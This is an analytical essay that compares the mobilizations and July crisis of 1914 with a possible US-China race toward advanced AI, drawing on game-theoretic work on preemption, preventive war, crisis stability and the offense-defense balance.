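# AI races and crisis instability: the comparison with the mobilizations of 1914

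## July 1914 and the comparison with the AI race

The July crisis was the five weeks between 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and 4 August, when Britain declared war on Germany. In those weeks a quarrel in the Balkans became the First World War. According to a familiar explanation, most of the governments did not want a general war but fought one because each feared being the last to have its army ready. Several writers have since compared the rivalry between the United States and China to the Europe of 1914, and a few have included artificial intelligence in the comparison. If the country that comes second in AI might be at the mercy of the first, fear of coming second could lead governments to act recklessly, even to go to war. Whether that follows depends on what happened in 1914 and on what coming first in AI would mean.

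### From Sarajevo to general war

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed one alliance in 1914. Russia, France and Britain were more loosely aligned in the Entente, and Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector. Little happened in public for more than three weeks after the assassination, but *July Crisis 1914*, an article by the historian Annika Mombauer in 1914-1918-online, describes how much went on in private. On 5 July an Austrian envoy reached Berlin and obtained the "blank cheque", a promise of German support even if a war with Serbia brought in Russia. Two days later ministers in Vienna, with only the Hungarian prime minister objecting, agreed to provoke that war with an ultimatum Serbia would have to refuse. They delayed the ultimatum because many of their soldiers were on harvest leave and because the French president was due to be in St Petersburg until 23 July, where he and the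 tsar could have agreed on a joint reply in person.

The ultimatum reached Belgrade at six in the evening on 23 July, and Serbia had forty-eight hours to answer. The dates for most of the steps that followed come from LibreTexts' *July Crisis*, and those for the announcements of 31 July come from *On This Day*.

| Date | Armies | Diplomacy and declarations of war |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Serbia and Austria-Hungary begin to mobilize against each other | Serbia accepts almost all the demands; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations |
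| 26 July | Russia starts its "period preparatory to war", with a partial mobilization of four districts in view | Britain proposes a conference; Berlin and Vienna do not take it up |
| 28 July | | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 30 July | The tsar authorizes general mobilization for the next day | The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, makes a late attempt to restrain Vienna |
| 31 July | Russia and Austria-Hungary announce general mobilization; Germany proclaims an "imminent danger of war" | Germany demands that Russia stop |
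| 1 August | Germany and France begin general mobilization | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg | Germany sends Belgium an ultimatum |
| 3 August | | Germany declares war on France; Italy stays neutral |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium | Britain declares war on Germany |

In peacetime, the continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform. The rest were reservists who had done their service and returned to civilian work. When mobilization was ordered, they reported to depots, collected uniforms and rifles, and traveled by rail to the frontier on a timetable that staff officers had drawn up years in advance. This took days in the quickest armies and weeks in the slowest, and neighboring countries could not miss it.

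Governments treated mobilization differently. France wanted Britain to see it as blameless, so it held back its own measures until it had reliable news of German ones, and it pulled its troops ten kilometers behind the border to prevent an accident from starting the fighting. Russian ministers insisted that their preparations did not make war unavoidable. The German deployment plan, by contrast, led directly into Luxembourg and Belgium. Historians still dispute how far such plans dictated the decision to go to war.

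### Why waiting could look fatal

The strongest version of the popular explanation starts from the assumption that no government wants a general war. An army whose reservists are still on trains cannot defend a frontier, so a power that starts several days late may lose the decisive battles before its men arrive. A government that sees its neighbor preparing must therefore prepare too, even if it thinks the neighbor is probably just being careful, because guessing wrong would mean defeat. The neighbor sees these preparations and reasons the same way. Each order makes sense when a minister signs it, but together the orders produce a war that none of the ministers would have chosen.

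Some evidence supports this view. Mombauer writes that all the great powers feared a major war was coming sooner or later, and the declarations of war followed the general mobilizations within hours or days. But pressure to mobilize can explain at most the last week of the crisis. For the first twenty-five days no government was in a hurry, and the one that most wanted a war put it off for the harvest. The great powers had also come through several earlier crises without fighting each other, even though they already had conscript armies and railways. Mombauer concludes that Vienna and Berlin created the crisis deliberately and accepted the risk of a European war, while the other capitals reacted. She quotes the historians Richard Hamilton and Holger Herwig, who found the idea of an unintended "slide" into war sharply at odds with the evidence. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Crisis Instability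 and Preemption*, also notes that scholars have challenged the older picture of a war caused by miscalculation and rigid mobilization schedules.

The main fear in Berlin was about the future balance of power. German generals had argued for war "the sooner the better" because Russia was enlarging its army and improving its railways, and they expected it to be too strong to beat in a few years. They would have had this fear even if Russia had not mobilized that July.

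### Terms

Strategists have separate terms for acting on these two fears. Preemption means attacking because the other side seems about to attack, and preventive war means attacking now because the other side will be stronger later. A government set on preemption has only days or hours to act, while one set on preventive war can choose its moment, as Vienna did, and may welcome a crisis as an occasion for war. The two motives can also reinforce each other, since leaders who already think a later war would be worse need less evidence of an imminent attack before they strike.

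Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by attacking first, so fear of an attack does not itself cause one. It is weak when a state would fare much better by attacking first than by waiting to be attacked. In the nuclear age, stability has rested largely on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A state with such forces can wait out an alarm because it could still retaliate if an attack came, but no power had an equivalent in 1914.

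Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the three might connect. AI systems that do AI research could produce better systems, which would do the research faster, and this "intelligence explosion" might carry one country from AGI to superintelligence before its rivals could respond. Some analysts fear that such a country could then locate an enemy's missile submarines or build a missile defense that lets nothing through, which would take away the enemy's second strike. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites for the opposing view,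 thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. If he is right, the second strike, the stabilizing element that was missing in 1914, would survive.

### Finishing, fielding and striking

In discussions of an AI race, "first" can mean three things. A country finishes first when it completes an advanced AI system before its rivals do, fields first when it puts such a system into military or economic use before they do, and strikes first when it attacks a rival, with or without AI.

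The country that finishes first could easily be different from the one that fields or strikes first. In *The AI Trilemma* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. A country could finish first but field late, because a new invention still has to pass through procurement, production and training. Fielding early is also dangerous, because if two armed forces hand more of their decisions to machines, both have less time to think in a crisis, even if neither has attacked anyone. The country with the most reason to strike might well be the one that is behind. Rendall and colleagues discuss cyberattacks and strikes on data centers as ways to halt a rival's program, but doubt that they would be feasible between nuclear powers.

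Each move in an AI race has a different counterpart in 1914. Russia's army and railway program resembles an AI project nearing completion, since rivals feared what it would make possible later. Mobilization is closer to fielding an AI system, because it readied forces and alarmed the neighbors. Only the crossing of the Luxembourg and Belgian frontiers corresponds to a strike, and Germany did that almost immediately after mobilizing. Nothing obvious ties the three AI moves together so tightly. A government can lose the race to finish without being attacked. Anyone who calls an AI race "like 1914" therefore still has to answer the main questions, which are what move a government would fear to make second and what would happen to it if it did.

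### Who has made the comparison

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, returned to the First World War repeatedly in the last three years of his life. In November 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Kissinger Warns Biden of Potential for U.S.-China Catastrophe* (2020), he said that without some basis for cooperation the world would slide into "a catastrophe comparable to World War I", and that modern military technologies would make such a crisis harder to control. His December 2022 essay on Ukraine, *The Push for Peace* in The Spectator, briefly gives the popular explanation of how the war began, that two alliances' strategies "had become linked by their respective schedules for mobilisation". Later in the essay, he turned to AI and warned that autonomous weapons able to identify threats for themselves were in a position to start their own war, but he did not connect this warning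 to the passage on mobilisation. He compared the war in Ukraine with 1916, when the belligerents missed a chance to negotiate.

His best-known version dates from the spring of 2023. In The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), he said the United States and China were in "the classic pre-World War One situation", where neither side had much room for political concessions and any disturbance of the equilibrium could be catastrophic. Neither condition is about moving first. He added that technology made the situation worse. Later in the conversation he imagined a country monopolizing the knowledge held in large language models and relying on power alone, and remarked that the people who started the First World War had expected it to end in six months. This parallel is about leaders who cannot foresee the consequences of what they do. He also gave AI as a reason the old pattern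 might not repeat. Tristan Bove (2023), reporting on the same interview for *Fortune*, quotes him as saying that powers of this type had historically been bound to fight, but that mutually assured destruction and AI made this "not a normal circumstance".

The Yale historian Odd Arne Westad makes a fuller case in his book *The Coming Storm* (2026), though AI plays little visible part in it. In an extract published by Literary Hub as *How World War I Foretold Our Current Age of Competing Nationalisms*, the parallels are the number of competing great powers, rising nationalism, tariffs, resentment of globalization, and the habit in Washington and Beijing of treating every dispute as proof of the other's hostility. Westad gives fear a central place, writing that war came because leaders were looking for signs that they would be attacked. AI appears once in the extract, alongside nuclear technology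 and space exploration, as a field in which the powers compete. Westad discussed the same theme in September with the head of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?* (2026), and none of the five takeaways the Council listed concerned AI.

James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations interviewed Westad in November 2026 for the Council's podcast *Is 2026 the New 1914?*. Westad explained why he prefers 1914 to the usual Cold War analogy, pointing to a multipolar system and to countries that turn against globalization as others catch up with them. Lindsay drew out the lessons in *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*. One is that wars can begin without leaders choosing them. He illustrates it by quoting Westad on people in 1914 who thought that if war had to come, it had better come now, but that is a preventive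 motive for choosing war. Another lesson is to end small conflicts before they spread. Here Lindsay adds, in a single clause about AI, that events may move even faster today because AI "increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach". His point concerns the fielding of AI, and neither man's published argument rests on a race to finish AGI.

Gavin's chapter compares technologies more directly. It examines the effects of cyber weapons and the railways of 1914 on crisis management, though it is not about AGI.

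### The AI competition in December 2026

American politicians and executives speak openly of a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. It is less clear what winning would mean, a question that GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026) put to a former White House adviser in November. Rendall and colleagues, who collect much of the American rhetoric, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The gap between the two countries is small by the usual measures. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available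 closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the military uses are most obvious. Both figures exclude any models that laboratories in either country have built but not released. Taiwan, the most likely place for a military crisis between the two countries, also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

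Forecasters now expect a breakthrough much sooner. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts collectively gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published far shorter estimates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. The forecasters who wrote it all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, none of them had given better than even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now put the chance at between 35 and 65 percent that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

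A government that expects AGI in the 2040s can treat a three-month lag as a commercial matter, but one that believes the November forecasts, and also believes that an intelligence explosion would follow, might see those three months as all the time it has left to act. So far few governments seem to reason this way. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for lack of concrete evidence, which is one reason they think a preventive attack is unlikely. This skepticism would weaken as the forecasts came to look right, and so would the restraint it provides.

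## How an advantage to whoever moves first can cause an unwanted war

A government that fears coming second will attack only if it also believes that waiting would be worse than war. During and after the Cold War, American strategists and political scientists worked out when a rational government would believe this, and arrived at one condition for preemption and another for preventive war. An AI race would have to meet at least one of these conditions to be dangerous in the way 1914 supposedly was.

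### The burglar and the homeowner

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the founding paper on this problem, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In his example, which he kept in the later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), an armed homeowner meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the homeowner would rather let him. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the homeowner expects him to shoot, and each further round of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire.

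Schelling modeled this as a game between two players, who can represent states. If neither attacks, each gets 1. A state that attacks by surprise gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. If both attack at once, each gets 0. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 1 | −0.5 |
| State attacks | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the state puts the chance that its rival will attack at p. Waiting yields 1 with probability 1 − p and −0.5 with probability p, an average of 1 − 1.5p. Attacking yields 0.5 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, an average of 0.5 − 0.5p. Waiting is better as long as p is below one half. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, waiting is better as long as p is below 1 − h. If h is 0.9, a state that still preferred peace to any other outcome would attack if it put the chance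 of being attacked above 10 percent.

Oddly, suspicions about the other side's suspicions make no difference in this game. Schelling gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent on both sides, each can see that it is too low to make the other attack in self-defense, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20 percent. If it is 80 percent on even one side, the other will attack to get in first, and the more erratic side, knowing this, will attack too. Both sides choose to attack if the original danger is high enough, and otherwise neither does.

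In Schelling's analysis, fear produces a real spiral only if it changes the likelihood of an attack by degrees. Nervousness can have this effect, and so can a warning system. A warning system may mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. A government that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival does the same. Both governments are acting rationally, but they end up less safe. Schelling calculated that two evenly matched rivals would be better off with no warning systems at all, provided they valued peace more than a successful surprise attack. But they would find it hard to agree even on less sensitive systems, because much of the sensitivity depends on instructions about how long to wait,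 which a rival cannot inspect.

Schelling also found that a state can gain by weakening its own ability to surprise. If one side has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally, the other will strike first, and both will get a payoff of 0. If that other side could not attack by surprise, it would gain nothing by striking and would wait, and both could expect more than 0. He compared the two states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and who should each be willing to buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford one.

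Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND economist, used a similar threshold to judge weapons. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined the "critical risk" as the chance of an enemy attack at which a government becomes indifferent between waiting and striking:

critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of suffering a first strike)

He applied it to a proposal to put fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them, so they would do little to deter one, but they could do great damage if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would have more to lose by waiting, so its critical risk would fall. The American critical risk would fall too, giving Moscow more reason to expect an attack. Missile submarines have the opposite effect, because they can survive to retaliate without adding much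 to a first strike.

### When no peaceful settlement can hold

In Schelling's game both sides like peace best, so each needs only reassurance that the other won't attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon thought it far-fetched that two governments would fail to talk their way out of such a coordination problem. His objection is weaker when an alarm leaves them only minutes to talk. Fearon started from a harder case, in which two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed.

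To apply this to states, imagine that A and B are dividing a territory worth 1. A wins a war with probability pf if it attacks first and ps if B does. War costs the two sides cA and cB, measured in the same units as the territory. Call A's share in a peaceful settlement x. Since A could attack and expect pf − cA, it will keep the peace only if x is at least that large. B could attack and expect 1 − ps − cB, so its own share, 1 − x, must be at least that large, which means that x can be no more than ps + cB. A share that satisfies both exists only if pf − cA is no greater than ps + cB, or:

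pf − ps ≤ cA + cB

The left side is the first-strike advantage, and the right side is the combined cost of war.

| pf | ps | Cost to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

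If each side has a 0.6 chance of winning when it attacks first and a 0.4 chance when it is attacked first, the first-strike advantage of 0.2 is smaller than the combined cost of war, 0.3, and a deal is possible. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.3, the advantage is 0.4 and no deal will hold. Both sides would still prefer an even split to attacking simultaneously, which would be worth about 0.35 to each. But a side that attacked first could expect 0.55, more than the 0.5 it would get from the split, so neither can trust the other to respect it.

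A first-move advantage can eliminate every deal that both sides would prefer to war only if it improves the odds of winning. Fearon shows that if attacking merely requires fewer resources than defending, the range of possible deals shrinks but does not disappear. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care mainly about survival may even become more cautious.

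### When a rival is getting stronger

Preventive war does not require a first-strike advantage. Fearon and the game theorist Robert Powell both trace it to a promise that a rising state cannot credibly make. A simplified version of the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which builds on Fearon's work, shows why the promise is not credible.

Suppose A and B share an asset that yields 1 a year for ten years. A war destroys a fifth of what remains and gives the winner the rest. There are two periods, this year and the nine years after it. A would win a war this year with probability 0.4, and its chances will improve next year and then stay the same.

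If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 10, or 4.8. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole of this year's yield, worth 1. From next year on, A will insist on at least what it could win by fighting. If A's chances of winning have risen only to 0.5, that is 0.5 × 0.8 × 9, or 3.6. B could then receive as much as 6.4 over the ten years, so it has no reason to fight. If A's chances have jumped to 0.8, A will insist on at least 5.76. B could then receive at most 4.24 by waiting, so it attacks now.

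Both would be better off with a binding agreement to share all ten years equally than if B attacked. B would get 5 instead of an expected 4.8, and A would get 5 instead of an expected 3.2. But by next year, A's half of what remained would be worth 4.5, and it could win 5.76 by fighting. A would then demand more, and B knows this in advance.

How fast A grows matters as well as how much. If its chances rose from 0.4 to 0.8 in yearly steps of 0.1, A could make large concessions in the early years, while B was still strong. B could receive up to about 6.1 over the decade, so it would not attack. A steady AI lead of a few months would be more like this slow case, and an intelligence explosion more like the sudden jump.

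For states that look far enough ahead, Powell's condition for war reduces to:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ must exceed 0.25. In the ten-year example, Δ must exceed about 0.32, because the concession A can make in the first year is a bigger part of the total.

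Fearon's condition is easier to meet than Powell's. In his model the declining state attacks if δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)², where p1 and p2 are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight states give to the next period compared with this one. As δ approaches 1, the right side shrinks toward zero, so very patient states would fight over even a small shift. The difference comes from two assumptions. Fearon treats the damage from war as a one-time loss and gives the rising state the whole benefit of avoiding war. Powell makes the damage permanent and gives that benefit to the declining state. The common claim that only a large and rapid shift makes war rational therefore depends partly on war doing lasting damage, which is a fair assumption for a war between great powers.

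In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power through oil. A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. European powers once did something like this, called "compensation", by letting their rivals gain territory when they gained it themselves.

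Powell also shows that preemption is a less obvious case of the same problem. A state that keeps negotiating when it could strike gives its rival the chance to strike first, which suddenly improves the rival's odds of winning.

### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons raise the cost terms in both conditions. In the last row of the table above, the first-strike advantage is still 0.4, but each side's costs have risen to 0.5, and there is twice as much room for a deal as there was with no first-strike advantage. Once the combined costs exceed 1, the value of the whole territory, no first-strike advantage can rule out a settlement, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Similarly, if war would destroy half the prize, Powell's condition for preventive war could be met only if the rising state's chance of winning increased by more than 1, which is impossible.

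But the costs in Fearon's condition are those each side expects from attacking first. A first strike that destroyed the enemy's nuclear forces would keep those costs low, so the protection depends on second-strike capability. Even with secure forces, some danger remains. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) examines the worry that a leader who thinks war is likely enough may strike first as the least bad option, despite the certainty of terrible retaliation. In Ellsberg's formula, if peace is worth 0, striking first −90 and suffering a first strike −100, striking first is the better choice only when the chance of being attacked exceeds 90 percent. If striking first would limit the loss to −20, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Powell also describes games that remain completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, so the advantage alone does not make a crisis unstable.

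These costs were lower in the first years of the Cold War, and some Americans considered attacking before they rose. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Powell's 2006 article treats this as a separate route to war, in which a state fights because one war looks cheaper than staying armed forever. *Striking First* (Betts 2003) describes how a navy secretary, a senator and a general promoted an attack on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and how officials weighed destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. Stalin soon died, and by the early 1970s Mao had become a tacit ally.

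### How often states have preempted

Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that first-strike advantages do not often cause wars by themselves. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the interstate wars since 1816 and counted as preemptive only those that broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found just three, which Betts lists as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967.

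Even these three cases are open to dispute. Historians disagree about whether the war in 1914 was preemptive or preventive. In Korea, China feared that American troops would cross its border, but Betts thinks they would almost certainly have stopped there. That war was preemptive only if judged by what China believed. Betts considers 1967 the one clear case in which preemption was right. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, and the evidence that the Arab states were preparing to attack was circumstantial but as strong as such evidence can be. Israel also had to call up its reservists to match the Arab armies, and it could not keep them away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse.

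Reiter's method could also understate the danger. His count leaves out both crises that nearly became wars and wars in which fear of an imminent attack was only a contributing cause. States also try to avoid being vulnerable to a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on submarines, so the count may be low partly because they succeeded. If 1914 belongs on the list, one of the three wars he counted was among the worst in history.

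Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used a different method and got a much higher figure. In at least 19 percent of the seventy-nine major interstate wars he examined from 1816 to 1997, a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. Under other coding rules, the share of preemptive and preventive wars rose as high as 33 percent, and his best estimate was 29 percent, or about twenty-three wars. His data do not show how imminent the threats were, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. But if Reiter's count is even roughly right, most of these wars must have been preventive.

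The political scientist Jack Levy also considers prevention the much more common motive. Fearon agrees, and quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon also cites Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. Another reason for caution about high counts is that, as Betts points out, most governments that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively.

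### Less room for mistakes

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to make every settlement unenforceable. If it were that large, leaders would conclude that one side was bound to attack whatever their diplomats agreed, and he finds none who reasoned this way even in July 1914. Their countries had already been living at peace with the same military technology. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

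In the table, when neither side gains by striking first, any share for A between 0.35 and 0.65 will keep the peace. A settlement at 0.5 holds even if the negotiators have misjudged one side's breaking point by 0.1. When a side's odds of winning are 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if it strikes second, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55, and the same mistake could lead to war.

Mistakes of this kind are common because governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. A first-strike advantage also makes these mistakes harder to correct. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Fearon writes, Japan was willing to compromise if Russia would, but the Russians underestimated its army. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned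 to win might have ruined the plan.

When there is little room for a deal, governments can also do less to show resolve without starting a war. Fearon suggests that this happened in 1914, when relatively few threatening moves committed Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia to fighting. The room for a deal depended on how large those governments believed the first-strike advantage to be. If they had thought defense was stronger, they would have had more settlements to choose from, and the same threats might not have led to war.

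## Belief in the attack before 1914

The great powers of continental Europe all went to war in 1914 with plans to attack, although machine guns, accurate artillery and barbed wire had made crossing open ground deadly. In the last years of the Cold War, several American political scientists used this mismatch to explain the war. They argued that leaders who wrongly thought attacking was easy would also have overrated the advantage of striking first. Critics reply that the leaders did not think attacking was easy, or that they went to war for other reasons.

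### Attack, defense and the security dilemma

Robert Jervis set out the terms of the debate in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. The dilemma is worse when the offense-defense balance favors the attacker, which for Jervis means that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

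He divided this into questions about money and timing. If it takes more than a dollar of defenses to offset a dollar of attacking forces, rivals will race to arm. If an army of a given size does better by striking than by waiting, it has the kind of first-strike advantage that Schelling and Fearon modeled.

Jervis also asked whether an outsider can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can build a fortress without alarming its neighbors because a fortress cannot be used to invade them, but a field army supported by a railway can either defend or invade. The two variables combine to produce four situations.

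| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive forces look like offensive ones | The most dangerous case, since every precaution looks like a threat | States alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may pay | The safest case |

Governments act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defense, and they may be wrong. Jervis wrote that before 1914 the "perceived advantage of the offense" made war look like the best way both to expand and to avoid a drastic loss of influence. If he is right, leaders behaved as if they were in the most dangerous of the four situations, whatever their weapons could do. A government could similarly overestimate the advantage that AI gives an attacker.

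### The cult of the offensive

The fullest account of this mistake is Stephen Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984). Most of its evidence is statements by soldiers and politicians. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, said in 1912 that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". A British general wrote that the defensive was never an acceptable role for a Briton. Some officers in Belgium, a small neutral country, wanted to attack so that the great powers would not ignore them.

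Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, used a calculation to argue that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation assumes that men running across a field shoot as well as men in a trench and are no easier to hit.

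Van Evera thinks Europeans largely overlooked the lessons of recent wars, but some had studied those wars closely and drawn a different lesson. Koenigsberg's *Review Essay of Military Strategy and the Origins of the First World War* summarizes the historian Michael Howard's work on observers of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. They saw Japanese infantry take defended trenches with the bayonet, and they saw Japan win the war despite an estimated 85,000 casualties. They concluded that troops with enough discipline could do the same in Europe.

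The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi respected the new firepower and still believed in attacking. He accepted that defense was stronger on the battlefield but thought the attacker had a large advantage in a war as a whole. Many Germans also expected weaker states to side with a strong one rather than unite against it, which made conquest look even easier.

Van Evera argued that a small edge in numbers can win a great deal of territory when attacking is easy, but little when defense is strong. A belief in easy attack should therefore make states keener to expand and more afraid of their neighbors. It should also raise the value of moving a few days early, make a rival's growth more alarming, and reward governments that keep secrets and act before others can respond. Van Evera found all of these effects in July 1914.

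Van Evera traces German expansionism to a belief that the country would be crushed unless it grew. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway. But not everyone in government thought the danger was real. In 1910 the official in charge of the foreign office, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, privately admitted that there would be no war unless Germany conjured one up. Van Evera replies that the public believed in the danger, and that this belief allowed or even forced politicians to act on it.

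On preemption, Van Evera quotes leaders who counted time in days and even hours. Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed answering German preparations. French and Russian officials also feared that Germany could mobilize in secret. In practice, governments usually detected secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two, so moving first could gain two to four days at most. But the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, said Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

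There is more evidence for a preventive motive. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years, and in mid-July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that Russia would soon "crush us by the number of her soldiers". He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose. Bethmann Hollweg admitted during the war that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". According to Van Evera, belief in the attack had helped create the problem, because Germany's buildup after 1912 provoked larger ones in France and Russia. Still, fear of Russian numbers does not prove that German leaders thought attacking was easy, since numbers also matter in a long war of attrition.

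Secrecy and haste left little time to correct mistakes. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia quickly to forestall mediation, and Germany kept its planned seizure of the Belgian rail junction at Liège so secret that even Bethmann Hollweg did not know about it. As late as 6 July, a senior British diplomat wrote that there was "no very urgent and pressing question" in the rest of Europe. Van Evera thinks historians have been too hard on the statesmen of 1914, who had days to make decisions that normally take much longer.

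He concludes that if leaders had understood the power of defense, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have been a minor, soon-forgotten disturbance. He thinks this holds even if the historian Fritz Fischer was right that Germany planned a war of conquest, because a government that expected its attacks to fail would have had less reason to plan one.

### Why general staffs preferred to attack

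In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive* (1984), summarized by the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), Jack Snyder argued that the belief in attack arose because attacking suited general staffs as organizations. An army can follow its own plan when it attacks but has to improvise when it defends. Offensive plans also leave diplomats less to do once a crisis begins, and the promise of a short, easy victory wins an army prestige and money. Where civilians had little control over the military, these preferences became national strategy.

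In Germany, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the victories of 1866 and 1870, came to believe that defense had become stronger than attack. In 1890 he proposed dividing the army between the eastern and western fronts. The general staff stopped considering this idea after Alfred von Schlieffen became its chief in 1891. Schlieffen wanted to send nearly the whole army through Belgium to defeat France before Russia was ready. Early drafts of his plan discussed its supply problems and the shortage of troops, but later drafts left these problems out, though no one had solved them.

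War games around 1900 had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack. In 1912, after Austria-Hungary complained about how little help it would get against Russia, the German staff tested a plan to attack in the east. In the game, the French broke through in the west before the Germans could reach Moscow. But the staff had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and given the German defenders an unrealistically small force.

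French officers used the doctrine of attack to protect their own position. After the Dreyfus affair, a scandal over the wrongful conviction of a Jewish officer, republican politicians distrusted the army. They cut military service to two years and wanted reservists to do more of the fighting. Both sides agreed that short-service conscripts could only defend, so a doctrine of all-out attack gave officers a reason to demand longer service. When General Victor Michel proposed to use reservists to hold a line along the Belgian border, which the Germans crossed in 1914, his rivals had him dismissed. Joffre replaced him in 1911 and secured three-year service in 1913.

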